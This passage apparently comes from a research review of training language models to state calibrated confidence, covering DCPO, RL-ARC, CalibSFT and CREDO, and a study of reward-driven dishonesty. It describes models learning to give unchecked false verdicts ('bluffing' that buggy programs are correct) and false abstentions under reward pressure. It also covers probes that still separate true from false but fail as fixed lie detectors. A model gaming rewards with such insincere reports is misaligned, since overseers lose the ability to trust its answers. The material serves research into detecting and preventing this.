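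Dividing the credit isn't enough to make honest estimates score best. DCPO compares the stated confidence with a target that combines the success rate of the whole group of attempts with whether this attempt was right. The penalty is the distance between the confidence and the target, not the squared distance, which rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is about 85% for a right attempt and 35% for a wrong one. Most attempts are right, so the model does best by always reporting 85%. On a problem that it solves 30% of the time, it does best by reporting 15%.

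*RL-ARC* keeps a single reward but has the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. It adds a penalty to RLCR's reward. When the answer is right, the penalty grows with the gap between the two confidences, and when the answer is wrong, it grows with confidence in the reasoning. On subjects outside the training data, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.17, compared with 0.22 under RLCR, and its accuracy was slightly higher. On mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 56.7%, below the 59.5% it reached with correctness-only training but above the 52.1% it reached with RLCR.

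This reward can favor understatement. If both penalties have a weight of one, a model that is 50% sure of its answer does best by reporting 40%, and one that is 80% sure does best by reporting 69%. But understatement probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. With only the penalty on wrong answers, a model could report no confidence in its reasoning and still do best by being honest about its confidence in its answer. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error was 0.15 with that penalty alone, 0.16 with both penalties and 0.20 with neither.

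### Training can't reinforce a number the model never states

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026; a different Wang from the underthinking study) found that, before reinforcement learning, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses and were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. Changing the reward alone can't fix this, because reinforcement learning works on the responses a model samples, and very few of those state low confidence.

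They show that the push towards any particular number is:

push = probability of stating the number × (its expected score − the average score)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and it states 95% in 98 out of 100 attempts and 30% in the other two. Stating 30% earns a much better Brier score on average. But training pushes the model towards 30% about 13 times more weakly than if it stated each number half the time, and 85% of groups of eight attempts won't include a 30% estimate.

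Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error but didn't make it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The training mostly moved probability between a few high confidence values. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer then gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The researchers select examples so that every target is equally common. The model learns confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Starting RLCR from this model instead of the original reduced the calibration error from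 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects. It also helped with four other rewards, including DCPO, and average accuracy rose by more than a point. Most of the extra computation goes to generating the 50 answers per question.

Calibration also improved when the researchers limited how long the model could think. With a budget of 10,000 tokens on AIME 2026, the calibration error fell from 22.7 points to 11.0. This matters because a stopping rule relies on the model's confidence before it has used all the tokens it could.

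### Reading the confidence directly

Another way around the problem is to stop sampling numbers. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low (this Fan is not the author of the missing-premise study). After each answer, their method, CREDO, divides the probability the model gives to the "high" token by the sum of the probabilities it gives to both. If "high" has a probability of 0.6 and "low" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This value changes smoothly with the model's weights, so training can calculate directly how to adjust them to reduce the squared error. With RLCR and DCPO, the model has to sample a better number before training can reinforce it.

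They compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, with these results on mathematics from a single training run each:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | How often a right answer ranks above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.7% | 0.174 | 82.0% |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 83.7% |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 84.6% |
| GRPO with a separate confidence head | 70.2% | 0.106 | 90.2% |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 93.3% |

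DCPO was less calibrated here than plain GRPO, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found, so results for these methods evidently depend on the training setup. The separate head did almost as well as CREDO on mathematics, although it had no influence on how the model learned to solve problems. But on programming problems, its error was 0.125, compared with 0.052 for CREDO. When the researchers kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward, the error on mathematics rose to 0.262, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the tokens directly.

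A continuous confidence is also more useful for decisions. On mathematics, RLCR's stated confidences gave users only 15 thresholds to choose from, while CREDO gave them 372. The wider choice matters because users pay different prices for tokens.

Even in theory, CREDO doesn't train the model to give fully honest estimates, because its target also mixes the attempt's own result with the group's success rate. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, but its working on this attempt suggests a 90% chance of being right. With the published settings, the optimal estimate under CREDO is about 72%. This estimate leaves out some of what the model could know about this attempt, though the mixing doesn't make the average confidence on a problem wrong.

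CREDO also uses the confidence to weight training, so that the model learns more from surprising results. Without this weighting, accuracy on mathematics fell to 72.1%. The weighting also slightly favors answers that produce low confidence, because a right answer gets more credit if the confidence was low and a wrong answer loses more if it was high. Limits on the weighting keep this effect small, and the direct training works against it.

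### When an unchecked verdict pays better

All these methods score confidence against a known result. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a reward can check one verdict but not another. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm by running the program. If it answers "correct", no set of tests can prove that answer right. The model gets a reward of b for "correct" without any check, r for "buggy" with a valid input, and zero for "buggy" with an invalid one.

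On a buggy program, then, "correct" is a false verdict that always pays b. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a bluff, although nothing in their argument requires an intention to deceive. The honest attempt pays r only if the model finds a valid input, which it does with probability p. In a group that contains both verdicts, GRPO favors the honest one if:

p × r / b > 1

For example, if p is 0.77 and b is 0.6, a reward of 0.83 for a valid attempt gives a ratio of 1.07, and the model should stay honest, but if the reward is 0.62, the ratio drops to 0.80 and the model should start bluffing. This is Chow's rule for answering or abstaining with the roles reversed, because here the dishonest verdict earns the guaranteed reward.

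They tested this mainly on logic puzzles, where a model with 3 billion parameters had to decide whether a goal followed from some facts and rules. A proof can settle these puzzles either way, but they deliberately rewarded the answer "it follows" without a valid proof, to imitate the programming case. They also tested two programming models and a small model that could answer "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

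The exact threshold depends on the training algorithm. These runs used a version of GRPO that omits the standard step of dividing scores by how much they vary within the group. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the standard version would lower the threshold on one set of puzzles to about 0.77, but they didn't train a model with it.

### Why a checker and a lottery end differently

Some runs just below the threshold recovered. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave an honest verdict a reward of r with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whether or not the attempt was valid. The checker and the lottery therefore had the same expected reward at the start.

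With the ratio starting at 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four checker runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at making them. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. The lottery rewarded bad attempts equally, so training under it did not favor better ones.

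The model might instead have raised its success rate by attempting only easier puzzles. The researchers checked this by comparing its attempts with the original model's results on the same puzzles. Of a 12-point rise in the share of valid attempts, about 11 points came from real improvement.

Honesty survives training only if attempts improve before they become too rare for training to reinforce. This can happen only in a narrow band of ratios. At a ratio of 0.80, every run collapsed, and at 0.93, one of two survived. For harder puzzles at 0.92, the researchers recorded a prediction in advance that each run under the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three did within 160 steps, but they ended between 20% and 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at almost zero.

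### The early dip and the danger of paying too much

Runs slightly above the threshold got worse before they got better. The simple ratio leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right verdict, and reinforcing it also makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is:

p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ

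κ = s × (W_correct × gap) / (W_buggy × b)

W measures how undecided the model is about each kind of program. It is the sum of h(1 − h) over the programs, where h is the probability of the verdict "buggy", so a program counts most when h is one half and not at all when the model is certain. The gap is the reward for the right verdict on a correct program minus the reward for the wrong one. The coupling, s, measures how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy programs. It was close to 1 in the models measured, so both updates moved the verdict by almost the same amount. The success rate p̃ is the average of p weighted by h(1 − h).

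Early in training, κ is large, and the model drifts towards "correct" everywhere. Once the model is certain about the correct programs, W_correct falls towards zero, κ disappears, and the simple ratio determines the outcome. In the puzzles, honesty fell from 99% to as low as 84% before recovering.

The dip was much deeper in the programming models. These are the results for one of them, before training and after 100 steps at different ratios:

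| p × r / b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model had stopped calling any buggy program buggy by step 30, and it was still recovering when training ended. Training it only on buggy programs removed this dip, but within 30 steps the model was calling every correct program buggy too.

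The last row shows the opposite danger: large rewards for finding bugs also push the model to report bugs in correct programs. From measurements before training, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this effect would dominate at ratios above about 2.2, and both programming models fit the prediction. So a large reward for the honest verdict on one kind of problem can make a model less honest on another. Measuring only how many bugs the model caught would lead to choosing the worse of the two surviving settings.

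### Paying generously, then cutting

The race suggests a training schedule in which developers start with a large reward for checked attempts and cut it after the model has become better at them. The cut should be safe once the model's current success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the puzzle model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. The trained model's success rate had risen to 0.87, so its ratio was 1.06, and it stayed between 89% and 99% honest. On the harder puzzles, they added a first phase that rewarded only verdicts with valid proofs. Three runs then stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where models trained without that phase fell to between 4% and 15%.

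The checking also matters during the generous phase. With a lottery in that phase, the model stayed honest but didn't improve, and after the cut it fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. That recovery started from a ratio of 0.93, so waiting for the ratio to exceed 1 may be overly cautious.

All of this comes from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each programming result comes from a single run.

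### When "I don't know" is the sure payment

The same analysis applies to abstaining, with the danger reversed. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters grade-school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost c. GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so adding c to all three changes nothing. "I don't know" then pays c for certain, a right answer pays 1 + c, and a wrong one pays nothing. Answering should survive if:

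p × (1 + c) / c > 1, or equivalently c < p / (1 − p)

The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold penalty was 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on only 1% to 3% of problems. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

Those abstentions were false claims of ignorance. Under Chow's rule, a model facing such a high penalty should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and this model could have been that sure on many of these problems. But training made "I don't know" more likely on one problem after another, without applying the rule separately to each, until the model used it for all of them.

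With a penalty 25% above the threshold, however, the model still answered 94% of problems, because within 40 steps its accuracy had risen past the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. The model again seems to have improved before it learned to stop answering, although the researchers didn't run a lottery here to confirm this. Measuring a model's accuracy before training therefore isn't enough to choose a penalty, since a small difference in how fast the model improves can determine whether it keeps answering.

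### Activations that still separate true from false

A model that stops giving honest verdicts may have lost the ability to tell the cases apart, or it may still have that ability but not report the result. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the puzzle model's activations before reinforcement learning and then left the probe unchanged. In ten collapsed runs, the model almost always answered that the goal followed, but the probe still ranked a puzzle where the goal followed above one where it didn't 92% to 99% of the time.

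So the collapse made the reports insincere. The model's activations contained a distinction that its verdicts left out, and the omission wasn't due to a lack of puzzle-solving capacity. As with other probes, this doesn't prove that the model uses the distinction when it answers.

The unchanged probe would also have been a poor lie detector. The activations for most puzzles where the goal didn't follow had shifted past the probe's original cutoff, so the probe classified between 55% and 98% of these puzzles as derivable, much as the model did. The probe's ranking of the puzzles still held, but developers would need fresh examples with known answers to set a new cutoff. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to fit a probe once and use it to monitor a model through training.

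Other evidence suggests that readouts work best on data similar to their training data. In the *RL-ARC* experiments, a separate estimator was trained on the mathematics answers of a model rewarded only for correctness. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 83% of the time on mathematics, but only 57% of the time on other subjects.

### From confidence to the value of more thinking

None of these studies trains an estimate of the gain from further thinking while that estimate affects the reward. SVR, which retries until it is confident enough, comes closest, but it rewards confidence only in the current answer.

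The threshold for unchecked verdicts probably carries over, because "more thinking won't help" usually goes unchecked too. Suppose developers give a reward of 0.5 for this report, because it saves tokens, and 1 whenever the model continues and repairs a wrong answer. If continuing would repair 40% of wrong answers, it would earn an average of 0.4 on them, which is 0.8 times the reward for the report. The model would then tend to learn to report that thinking won't help when it clearly would. Problems where the answer is already right would strengthen this tendency, because the report is true for them. A much larger reward for repairs could instead make the model continue when it has nothing left to fix.

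Branching a random sample of chains, as described in the previous section, would let developers check both verdicts and stop rewarding unchecked ones. The puzzle results suggest that this would help, since the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest when training rewarded only verdicts with valid proofs. But branching would be less conclusive than a proof, because one continued chain gives only a noisy sample of what more thinking would achieve.

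The methods for repairing confidence carry over less directly to estimating the gain from further computation. A model could estimate this gain by subtracting its confidence in the current answer from its forecast for a later one, but even the better methods have calibration errors of five to ten points, which is often more than the gain from another 1,000 tokens. The errors would cancel if the model were equally overconfident about both answers, but these experiments don't test whether it is.
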